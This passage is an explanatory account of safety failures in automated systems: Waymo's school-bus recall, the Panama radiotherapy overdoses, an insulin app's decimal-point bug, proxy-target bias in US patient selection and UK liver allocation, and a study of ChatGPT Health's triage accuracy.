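The agent's answer was an execution error, like the controller's wrong pressure setting on the approach to Paris. If the agent and the operating procedures are part of the system, there may also have been a requirements error, because one mistaken answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo could require a second person to confirm such an answer, or make the car wait until the stop arms retract. Either rule would sometimes delay traffic needlessly, but school bus stops rarely last long.

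The incident also shows that adding a person does not always provide an independent check. The car's software referred a question about the bus to the agent, who answered it wrongly. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the error, so it is unclear whether the cause was the video, the wording of the question, the agent's training or a simple slip.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the event to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about companies' use of remote staff. By early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

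### Changing the rules for a whole fleet

Waymo owns its cars and can update them without asking anyone to take them to a garage. In November 2025, it installed the new rule on every affected car within 12 days, before it had decided to classify the change as a recall.

Waymo later identified an event on 22 September as the first known case of the problem. On 30 October, 38 days after that event, it decided to send out a correction, and it finished doing so on 17 November, 18 days later. Recognising the pattern sooner would therefore have saved more time than installing the correction faster.

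Updating every car's software can also spread a mistake. Human drivers who pass school buses decide separately, whereas thousands of cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same situation. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that stopped both of NATS's computers. Waymo installs new releases gradually, which can limit the damage, but only if the early cars encounter the situation and somebody notices the mistake.

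In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop, even if the water was too deep to drive through. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that all the affected cars had already received an interim remedy. Software updates can quickly add a missing requirement once somebody has found it, but finding other gaps still depends on testing and on reports from the road.

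### What an average crash rate can hide

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who said when the recall was announced that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This matches the 92 per cent reduction that BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* attributes to the company (1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92). Waymo also claims 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes.

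The company made these comparisons itself. If they are accurate and compare similar roads and conditions, they are strong evidence that its cars prevent many injuries overall. The nineteen traffic violations do not refute them, because none involved a collision.

However, a good average can hide a bad record in one type of situation. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 pedestrian injuries, one of them beside a stopped school bus, and driverless cars cause eight, five of them beside stopped school buses. The driverless cars would cause 92 per cent fewer injuries overall, but five times as many beside school buses. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that Waymo's record looks like this.

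An injury rate also leaves out illegal passes that hurt nobody, so it could not have revealed the school bus problem. It combines results from different software versions, so a fault introduced in a new release may take a long time to affect the overall rate.

Averages are also uncertain when events are rare. Cruise described its 2023 accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. By the usual statistical methods, one event in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The rate also doesn't measure how the car behaves after it hits somebody.

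For school buses, a fairer comparison would be the share of stopped buses that Waymo cars and human drivers each pass illegally. Human drivers may not do well either. At the Austin stop on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus besides the Waymo car. One stop is far too little for a comparison, though, and the 19 incidents in Austin cannot give a rate because nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars waited for correctly. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the rates.

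## Dose calculators for radiotherapy and insulin

A dose calculator passes its answer to a person who usually has time to question it, whereas a driverless car acts on its own decisions within seconds. This human check failed at Panama's National Oncology Institute, where 28 cancer patients received too much radiation between August 2000 and March 2001. Most of the overdoses were large, and the worst was about double the prescribed dose. In 2023, an insulin pump app could turn 0.2 units into 2, so its users had to check the dose themselves.

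Panama asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help, and a team of experts arrived in May 2001. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that eight of the 28 patients had died by then, at least five of them probably from radiation. Borrás, a medical physicist who recalculated the patients' doses for the Pan American Health Organization, reports 23 deaths by August 2005 in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006), at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation.

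### What the software works out

In radiotherapy, a doctor prescribes a dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. A typical course gives about 2 Gy a session for several weeks. The institute's machine used radioactive cobalt, which gives off radiation at a rate nobody can adjust, so staff controlled the dose by timing the beam. The time needed to deliver 2 Gy to the tumour depends on the strength of the cobalt that month, the width of the beam, the depth of the tumour and anything placed in the beam's path. Physicists can calculate this time with printed tables and a pocket calculator, but a planning program is faster. The program in Panama only calculated the treatment time, whereas the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, controlled the machine itself.

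An insulin dose takes less arithmetic to calculate than a radiotherapy dose. Suppose a person with diabetes is about to eat 45 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 15 grams, so they need 3 units for the meal. Their blood glucose is 180 mg/dL, which is 60 above their target, and one unit lowers it by 60, so they add a fourth unit. If half a unit from an earlier dose is still working, they subtract it and take 3.5 units.

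Wrong results from dose calculations often look reasonable. Beam times of 0.7 and 1.3 minutes are both ordinary, and many people take 2 units of insulin with a snack. Patients can't feel how much radiation they are getting, and a complication doesn't prove that the dose was wrong, because even a correct course of radiotherapy causes complications in about 5 per cent of patients. Doctors accept that rate because lower doses would cure few tumours.

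Too little radiation is even harder to notice. At a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, staff who had not fully understood or tested their planning system underdosed 1,045 patients between 1982 and 1990, according to Borrás.

### Five blocks in a program built for four

Shielding blocks are pieces of dense material that staff place in the beam to protect healthy tissue. The blocks in Panama let through about 5 per cent of the radiation. To include a block in the calculation, a physicist traced its outline on an electronic tablet.

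The planning program, from the St Louis company Multidata, accepted at most four blocks per beam when it mapped the dose across the body. One of the institute's doctors wanted a fifth for some patients, to cover the scar from a hysterectomy. At first the physicists used all five blocks in the treatment but left the smallest out of the calculation. Patients then received a few per cent too little radiation, because the program counted radiation scattered from tissue that the fifth block shielded. The physicists understood this and accepted it for the time being.

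In August 2000 they found that the program would accept several blocks entered as one. They traced one loop along the inner edges of all the blocks and a second along the outer edges. This was also quicker than tracing each block, and they began to use it for patients who had only four. Borrás mentions just three patients with five blocks among the 28 who received overdoses, so most of them did not need the workaround.

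### Two loops in the same direction

The calculated time depended on which way the physicist traced the two loops. It was essentially correct if one ran clockwise and the other anticlockwise, but about twice as long as it should have been if both ran the same way. For one rectal treatment plan, the program calculated 1.01 minutes per session with two loops in the same direction, and 0.50 minutes when the physicists entered the blocks one by one.

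Nobody had written the new method down, so staff traced the loops both ways without knowing that the difference mattered. They entered the blocks as a single outline for 56 patients. Half of these patients got the harmful version and received on average 65 per cent too much radiation, while the other half received on average 6 per cent too much.

The IAEA team tried different shapes in the program and found that the number of blocks was not the problem. One small block in a corner, traced with two loops in the same direction, was enough to cause the error, and enlarging the blocked area made little difference.

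The results would fit a common method of deciding whether a point lies inside an outline, which is to count how many times the line goes round the point. Around the open middle of the beam, two loops in opposite directions cancel out, so the program correctly treats the middle as unshielded. Two loops in the same direction add up to two, so the program would treat the middle as part of the block. This is a guess, because the tests did not reveal how the code worked. Consultants from a cancer centre in Houston suspected only that the program failed to account for scattered radiation.

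The program displayed no warning, and it drew a diagram with all the blocks in the right places, which suggested to the physicists that it had processed their entry correctly.

### One session with a right and a wrong time

The IAEA's figures are detailed enough to redo the calculation for one patient, a woman treated for cervical cancer in January 2001. Four beams crossed at the tumour, from the front, back, right and left. The cobalt source gave 1.75 Gy a minute under standard conditions. For the front beam, the width of the field raised this rate by 5 per cent. Of that dose, 51 per cent reached the tumour, 12 centimetres deep, and the tray that held the blocks let through 98.2 per cent. This beam therefore gave the tumour 0.92 Gy a minute (1.75 × 1.05 × 0.51 × 0.982).

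| Beam | Depth of tumour | Gy per minute at the tumour | Dose in 0.69 minutes | Dose in the time used (1.32 to 1.33 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 12 cm | 0.92 | 0.63 Gy | 1.21 Gy |
| Back | 12 cm | 0.92 | 0.63 Gy | 1.21 Gy |
| Right | 18.5 cm | 0.53 | 0.36 Gy | 0.70 Gy |
| Left | 18.5 cm | 0.53 | 0.36 Gy | 0.70 Gy |
| All four | | 2.89 | 2.0 Gy | 3.8 Gy |

The institute's doctors prescribed between 1.8 and 2 Gy a session. If her prescribed dose was 2 Gy and all four beams were meant to run for the same time, each should have run for 0.69 minutes (2 ÷ 2.89). The program's times gave her a dose 91 per cent higher than prescribed.

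The harm grew faster than the dose, because healthy cells repair less of the damage when each session is large. Physicists compare courses of treatment by converting each total dose into the dose that would have the same effect in sessions of 2 Gy. For late damage to the intestine, they multiply the total by (d + 3) ÷ (2 + 3), where d is the dose per session. The woman received 61.2 Gy in 16 sessions, equivalent to about 83 Gy (61.2 × 6.82 ÷ 5). Sixteen correct sessions would have given her 32 Gy, so nearly doubling the time had about 2.6 times the effect. Her doctors stopped the treatment early because of diarrhoea and dehydration. She died about seven weeks later, and the IAEA team attributed her death to radiation.

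### Seven months of checks that passed

Two physicists at the institute signed each patient's chart to confirm that the prescription and the program's results had been copied correctly. Neither recalculated the treatment time, because they assumed the program was right.

Outside auditors also missed the problem. In February 2001, while patients were still receiving overdoses, they used the program to plan a treatment with one block, irradiated a tank of water and measured the dose. The measured dose was within 2.1 per cent of the prescription. The auditors could not have known about the new way of entering blocks, because no written procedure described it.

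Doctors noticed in November 2000 that some patients had unusually long bouts of diarrhoea. They asked the physicists to review the treatment plans, and the physicists found nothing wrong. More patients fell ill in December, but the physicists did not trace the problem to the treatment times until March.

The treatment times were a clue, because they were about twice those of other patients with similar cancers. But the staff treated 70 to 80 people a day on one machine, from six in the morning until nine at night, and doctors followed up their patients at a different hospital. Borrás thinks the physicists should also have noticed the odd shape of the dose maps, but the IAEA team considered the difference less obvious once several beams overlapped. Calculating the treatment time independently is a more reliable check than depending on busy staff to notice an odd shape.

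### The insulin app that lost a decimal point

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump for people aged two and over with type 1 diabetes. Its app suggests a dose based on the user's carbohydrate intake, glucose level and earlier insulin, much as in the example above, and the user can change the suggestion.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration notice *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character the user typed. An entry of ".2" became 2 units, ten times the intended dose, and ".20" could become 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose. Typing "0.2" avoided the problem. According to the agency's recall database, the fault arose when users changed a dose, so the app could calculate a dose correctly and the pump could still deliver far too much insulin.

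If one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 60 mg/dL, they need 0.2 units to go from 132 mg/dL to 120. Taking 2 units instead would, by the same arithmetic, lower it to 12 mg/dL, which could kill them. Eating sugar in time can limit the fall, but only if the person notices it.

The app displayed the wrong amount twice, on the calculator screen and on a confirmation screen, so an attentive user could still catch it. The FDA knew of two injuries and no deaths. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the US, and the FDA put it in its most serious class. Insulet began the recall on 7 November 2023, wrote to users on 30 November and released corrected software on 7 December. After 20 December, the app would not work until the user had installed the update.

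The fault seems to have arrived with a newer version of the software. According to Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023), it affected versions 1.1 to 1.2.3 of the phone app but not the separate controllers that Insulet supplied in the US, which ran version 1.0.91. Insulet's *Field Safety Notification* (2023) warned users of the British controllers, which ran version 1.2.0 and did have the fault. NATS's flight plan software also lost a protection in a rewrite.

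### User error, missing check or faulty calculation

Multidata had a case for blaming the users in Panama. It pointed out that its manual stated the limit on blocks and recommended checking results by measurement before using them. The physicists worked around the limit without asking the company or testing the new method. On this view, the program was sound but received bad input, so the overdoses resulted from an execution error. In November 2004, a Panamanian court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison and acquitted a third. Both convicted physicists appealed.

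In the users' defence, the manual never explained how to trace a block, and it stated elsewhere that the direction of an outline made no difference. The program accepted their entry, drew it correctly and then miscalculated the treatment time. If Multidata never intended the program to handle double loops, the lack of a requirement to reject them was a requirements error. A physicist who saw an error message in August 2000 would have gone back to entering four blocks.

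There is also evidence of an implementation error. Multidata had received at least six complaints about miscalculations with certain block shapes. The American regulator found that the company had not identified the cause in its code and that the newest version could make the same mistake. If the program was supposed to calculate correctly for any outline it accepted, it did not meet its requirements.

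The FDA's statement on the overdoses listed three contributing factors: how staff entered the blocks, how the software interpreted them, and the lack of any check on the plans. All three were real, but "user error" is the least useful label, because half of the 56 patients received nearly the right dose from the same workaround, and the only difference was the direction in which somebody moved a pen. Punishing that person leaves the program unchanged, so it can mislead the next user. A US court decree barred the company, Multidata, from making and distributing medical devices. The FDA's later notice, *Discontinue Use of Multidata Systems International Corp. Radiation Therapy Devices*, accused it of breaking that decree.

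The insulin app's error is easier to classify. When users typed ".2", the app read it as 2. Any sensible requirement would say that ".2" means 0.2, so this was an implementation error, and a tester could have found it by typing those two characters. Users who confirmed 2 units arguably made the final mistake, but it was an understandable one, because people with diabetes confirm doses several times a day and the amount is nearly always what they typed.

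Better input checks would have helped in both cases. A fixed maximum dose would stop 20 units for a small child but not 2 units for an adult. A better check would compare the registered dose with the one the app had just calculated. If the app suggested 0.3 units and then registered 2, it could have asked the user to type the amount again. Multidata's program could have compared the treatment time with and without the blocks. In the IAEA tests, shielding the corners of a beam hardly changed the dose in the middle, so a doubled time should have triggered a warning.

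Asking users to confirm a displayed input works only if the display shows what the machine will use. The insulin app did this, since the pump delivered the amount on the screen. In Panama the software displayed a correct diagram but made a calculation error, so checking the diagram carefully would not have revealed the error and would have made the physicists more confident in the result.

### Recalculating the dose independently

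The calculation in the table above is essentially the check that the institute left out. A second person calculates the treatment time from the prescription, depth and beam size without using the program, then compares the result with the program's. For the woman with cervical cancer, that person would have calculated 0.69 minutes and seen 1.32 on the printout.

A gap that large could not have been mistaken for rounding error. When auditors compared hand calculations with the program's results for randomly selected patients at the institute in 1999, the treatment times agreed to within 1 per cent. The accepted tolerance for a delivered dose is 5 per cent. Hand checks would also have been manageable, since the institute gave radiotherapy to about 1,100 people in 2000, or four to five new patients per working day.

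The second calculation has to start from the prescription, not from the program's answer. One of the 28 patients left after six sessions and completed his treatment at a private clinic. The physicist there, who also worked at the institute, took the institute's treatment time and adjusted it for the strength of the clinic's cobalt source, so the error carried over. The IAEA team had believed that this patient's overdose was small, but Borrás found that he had received 93 Gy instead of 65.

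Even a properly independent calculation usually covers a single point, so it can miss an error elsewhere in the body. If someone measured the tumour's depth wrongly, the program and the person checking it will agree on the wrong treatment time, just as the A330's computers agreed on the same wrong angle. The calculation also can't show that a doctor prescribed the wrong dose.

Measuring the dose can reveal some errors that calculations miss. Before the first session, staff can irradiate a tank of water as the auditors did, but using the patient's actual plan. They can also place small radiation detectors on the patient during treatment. These detect an error only after the patient has received some of the dose, but one session at double the intended dose does far less harm than twenty. The IAEA team recommended routine hand calculations and the use of detectors on patients as far as practicable,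 but acknowledged that some countries would struggle to find the equipment and trained staff.

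## Choosing patients by predicted cost and predicted survival

American hospitals use a program to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, but the hospitals needed to know how ill each patient would be. An independent calculation would have exposed the wrong treatment times in Panama, but not this error, because the program's calculations were correct. The British scheme for offering donor livers has a related problem. It ranks patients by how much longer a transplant would keep them alive, but counts only the first five years.

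In both cases, the designers could not measure their real aim, so they had a computer predict a stand-in for it. Data scientists call such a stand-in a *proxy*, and they call the quantity a model learns to predict its *label* or target. Choosing a poor proxy is a requirements error. Better code or a more accurate model cannot fix it, because the model would still be predicting the wrong quantity.

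### Predicted cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had its inputs, its predictions and records of the patients' later outcomes, which outsiders rarely have. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

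The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A tester who checked only these numbers would have found no sign that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients.

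The same comparison gives a very different result for health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients.

The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust or bias between patients and doctors. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, observe that when people cannot get treatment, less is by definition spent on them.

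### Four invented patients

Suppose a programme has two places and four candidates. Treating each chronic illness costs $4,000 a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, but only $2,000 for those who can't, because they miss half their care.

| Patient | Access to a doctor | Chronic illnesses | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Chosen by cost | Chosen by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
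| A | Easy | 5 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Easy | 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes | No |
| C | Difficult | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| D | Difficult | 2 | $4,000 | $4,000 | No | No |

The predictions are perfect, yet the programme takes B and leaves out C, who has two more illnesses than B. A more accurate model therefore could not help C. Withholding data on patients' access to doctors from the model would not help either, because C's past bills would still be low. For the same reason, leaving out race did not protect Black patients in the real case.

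### Training on a different target

To measure the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A programme that chose patients by need would probably not reach 46.5 per cent in practice. The simulation only replaced white patients with Black patients, so no sicker white patient below the threshold gained a place. It also used illnesses from the year that the score was meant to predict, and that information would not be available when patients were chosen.

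A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
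| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's structure and inputs but trained it to predict an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

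Doctors saw the patients' records and had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected some of the bias, but they corrected little of it. The enrolled group was 19.2 per cent Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy for health. It depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If this affects Black patients more, the true gap in health is larger than the study found.

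### How the liver score works

The UK has seven liver transplant centres and too few donor livers. Before 2018, livers went to centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, set up a working group in 2013 to find a better system. The group had to find the one that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the existing system with allocation by need, by utility and by benefit, meaning the net years of life gained. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life.

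Since March 2018, the scheme has offered livers from brain-dead donors through a national list. Most patients' place on the list depends on their Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a computer predicts how long each suitable patient would live with and without it. The score is the difference, in days. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the same patient can score differently for different livers.

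The score counts survival only up to five years, or 1,826 days. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 years with one. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 12. But the score counts only 2 of the younger patient's added years (5 − 3) and 4 of the older patient's (5 − 1), so the older patient gets the liver.

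There is a reasonable argument for some cut-off, because a prediction 40 years ahead would have to rely on patients who had their transplants decades ago, when treatment was different. But a five-year limit excludes far more of a young patient's benefit than an old patient's.

### Why older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers published a modelling study based on 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers added representative synthetic data and calculated scores by age. These were the medians:

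| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients were no more severely ill than the younger ones. Both groups had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the British measure of how advanced liver disease is.

Almost all of the difference in scores between younger and older patients comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The model predicts that older patients would die about three times as soon without a new liver, so they rank higher. With a transplant, both groups live for 86 to 88 per cent of the five years that the score covers. Any advantage younger patients have after a transplant comes mostly after year five, which the score does not include.

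Older people may well die sooner than younger people with equally advanced liver disease. But the researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting list data might make the predictions inaccurate. For example, very sick patients often get a liver quickly, so such data don't show how long they would have lived without one.

In the study, some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer before they were ill enough to join the waiting list, which requires a UKELD of 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not favour either age group.

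AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes a stronger claim from the Financial Times. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The modelling study supports only a weaker claim, that younger patients faced a much higher bar.

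### The dispute over cancer

The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the scheme also covers adults with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. These patients are hard to compare with the others because their livers may still work fairly well, while the main danger is that the tumour will grow or spread.

A benefit score could in principle help, because it measures every patient's benefit in days of life. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues this from American data, noting that patients with the cancer have had shorter waits and lower death rates than other patients under the American rules. A fair common scale might therefore rank some cancer patients lower than before.

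The British score's handling of this is disputed. In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the score's output and called for more transparency. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), transplant doctors in Leeds and London, replied in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back.

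If the doctors are right, a low score is correct for many young cancer patients, who can safely wait and would gain less. But this does not justify the low scores given to young people without cancer.

### Fewer deaths or more years of life

The scheme's results are its best defence. Allen and colleagues found that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The scheme gave more livers to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the list became equal across ages.

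The disagreement is therefore partly about the scheme's aim. Equal death rates are a success if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. But if it is to gain as many years of life as possible, a death at 30 is a greater loss than a death at 65, and a five-year count is a poor measure of the years gained. NHS Blood and Transplant's official web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives both aims. The score has done well by the first aim, but it contains a requirements error when judged by the second.

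### Changes to the score by 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score several times. It updated the estimates behind the calculation in October 2022, according to its 90-month monitoring report, and in May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

A committee led by the liver specialist Douglas Thorburn, who had co-written the favourable evaluation of the first two years, then reviewed the whole scheme. In April 2025 a group of charities asked the committee to have the calculation peer reviewed, reconsider the weight given to age and take quality of life into account (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

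The committee's draft went a long way towards these requests. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's statement of September 2025, it recommended:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for certain diagnoses
- a way for patients to appeal, and a tool for calculating their scores

A score based on need would avoid the five-year problem, because it would not require predicting survival after a transplant. But livers could then go to very ill patients who would gain little from them, which the benefit score was meant to prevent.

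By December 2025 the committee had finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of its recommendations. Rowe co-wrote the critical letter in 2023. In July 2026 the official web page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

### Checking something the model does not predict

Errors of this kind can go unnoticed when a system predicts its chosen target accurately or, as with crash rates, when the overall result is good. The American algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, and the British scheme reduced deaths on the waiting list. Researchers found the problems when they divided patients into groups and compared them on something other than the target. Black patients had more illnesses than white patients with the same score, and younger patients had lower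 scores than older patients whose disease was equally severe.

The check needs both parts, because comparing costs by race would have missed the bias, and so would comparing the average number of illnesses at each score without separating the patients by race. Patients and doctors can also do a version of the check if they have a way to calculate scores. AI Snake Oil describes a liver patient who used an app to discover how the score worked against her, and argues that people can understand how an algorithm behaves without knowing how it works inside.

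The check is less reliable for small groups, just as crash rates are less reliable when crashes are rare. Among 20 patients, one extra death raises the annual death rate by five percentage points, so the check may need several years of data.

Different tests of fairness can also conflict. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds requires that people with the same outcome are equally likely to get the correct prediction in every group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that a model can meet both only in special cases, such as when it makes no mistakes. It adds that neither test rules out bias already present in the recorded outcomes. Low medical costs are an example of such bias. A team therefore has to decide which outcome matters before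 it chooses a test.

### When a stand-in is all there is

Using a proxy is often unavoidable. No single measure captures health, while insurers record the cost of every treatment. The American programmes needed to know how much each patient would gain from extra care, but no database contains that, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without that care. The same problem arises when choosing patients for liver transplants.

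Cost was also a defensible choice, because one purpose of the programmes was to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A developer who followed industry practice therefore had little reason to suspect a problem.

Before settling on a proxy, developers can make the same kind of comparison as with the three retrained models, training a model on each of several plausible targets and comparing which patients each one selects. The choice matters little if the lists are nearly the same, but if one list has almost twice as many Black patients as another, somebody with medical knowledge should decide which target is closest to the system's purpose.

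With a simple score such as UKELD, a doctor can see why a patient ranks low, and a committee can change one weight without rebuilding a calculation with 28 inputs. But simple scores leave out relevant information. The liver review acknowledged that the risk of death alone does not capture a patient's need, so it favoured adding quality of life, although it found few validated tools for measuring quality of life.

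Any proxy can also become less accurate as treatments and patients change, so it needs regular review and somebody with the authority and budget to change it. NHS Blood and Transplant monitored its scheme for years, yet PSC Support complained that some changes agreed by its advisers had not taken effect after more than five years. The American manufacturer's repair was much easier because it could keep the same software and change only what the model was trained to predict.

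## Medical triage by a language model

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care. Nurses do it when they send a patient with chest pain straight to a doctor and ask one with a sore throat to wait. People at home also do it when they decide whether to rest, book an appointment or call an ambulance, and many now ask a chatbot first. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

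The developers of the hospital and liver programs each chose one quantity to predict, so outsiders could debate that choice. A chatbot has no equivalent quantity, and nobody writes down what it should answer for each combination of symptoms.

### Advice without a written rule

A conventional triage program might contain a rule that sends people with asthma to an emergency department if they still wheeze after using their inhaler four times. A doctor can read the rule and object to it, and a tester can check whether the program follows it.

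A *large language model* writes its advice word by word from patterns it has learned. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of it medical, and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians had scored the outputs of OpenAI's models more than 600,000 times by January 2026. According to OpenAI, these scores helped train the model behind ChatGPT Health to tell people when they need more urgent care.

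### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began collecting its answers for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). ChatGPT Health was then running on a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before answering.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood test results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark from a friend or relative, or adding an obstacle such as lack of transport. This gave 960 answers (30 × 2 × 16).

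Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was, using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. For half of the cases they accepted only one level of urgency. These are the results for those cases:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Too cautious | Not cautious enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | Not possible |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
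| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | Not possible | 51.6% |

The excess caution was fairly mild, since ChatGPT Health never recommended an emergency department for people who could stay at home. The missed emergencies were more serious. In 33 of 64 answers, it told a patient who needed emergency care to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

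But those 64 answers came from only two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers. Counting all six scenarios would lower the miss rate from 52 to 17 per cent (33 ÷ 192). Neither figure measures how often real users get bad advice, because the researchers did not choose the scenarios to match how common each emergency is.

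The explanations are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of trouble breathing, but gave it less weight because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and his co-authors concluded that ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies but failed when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

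### What changed the answers

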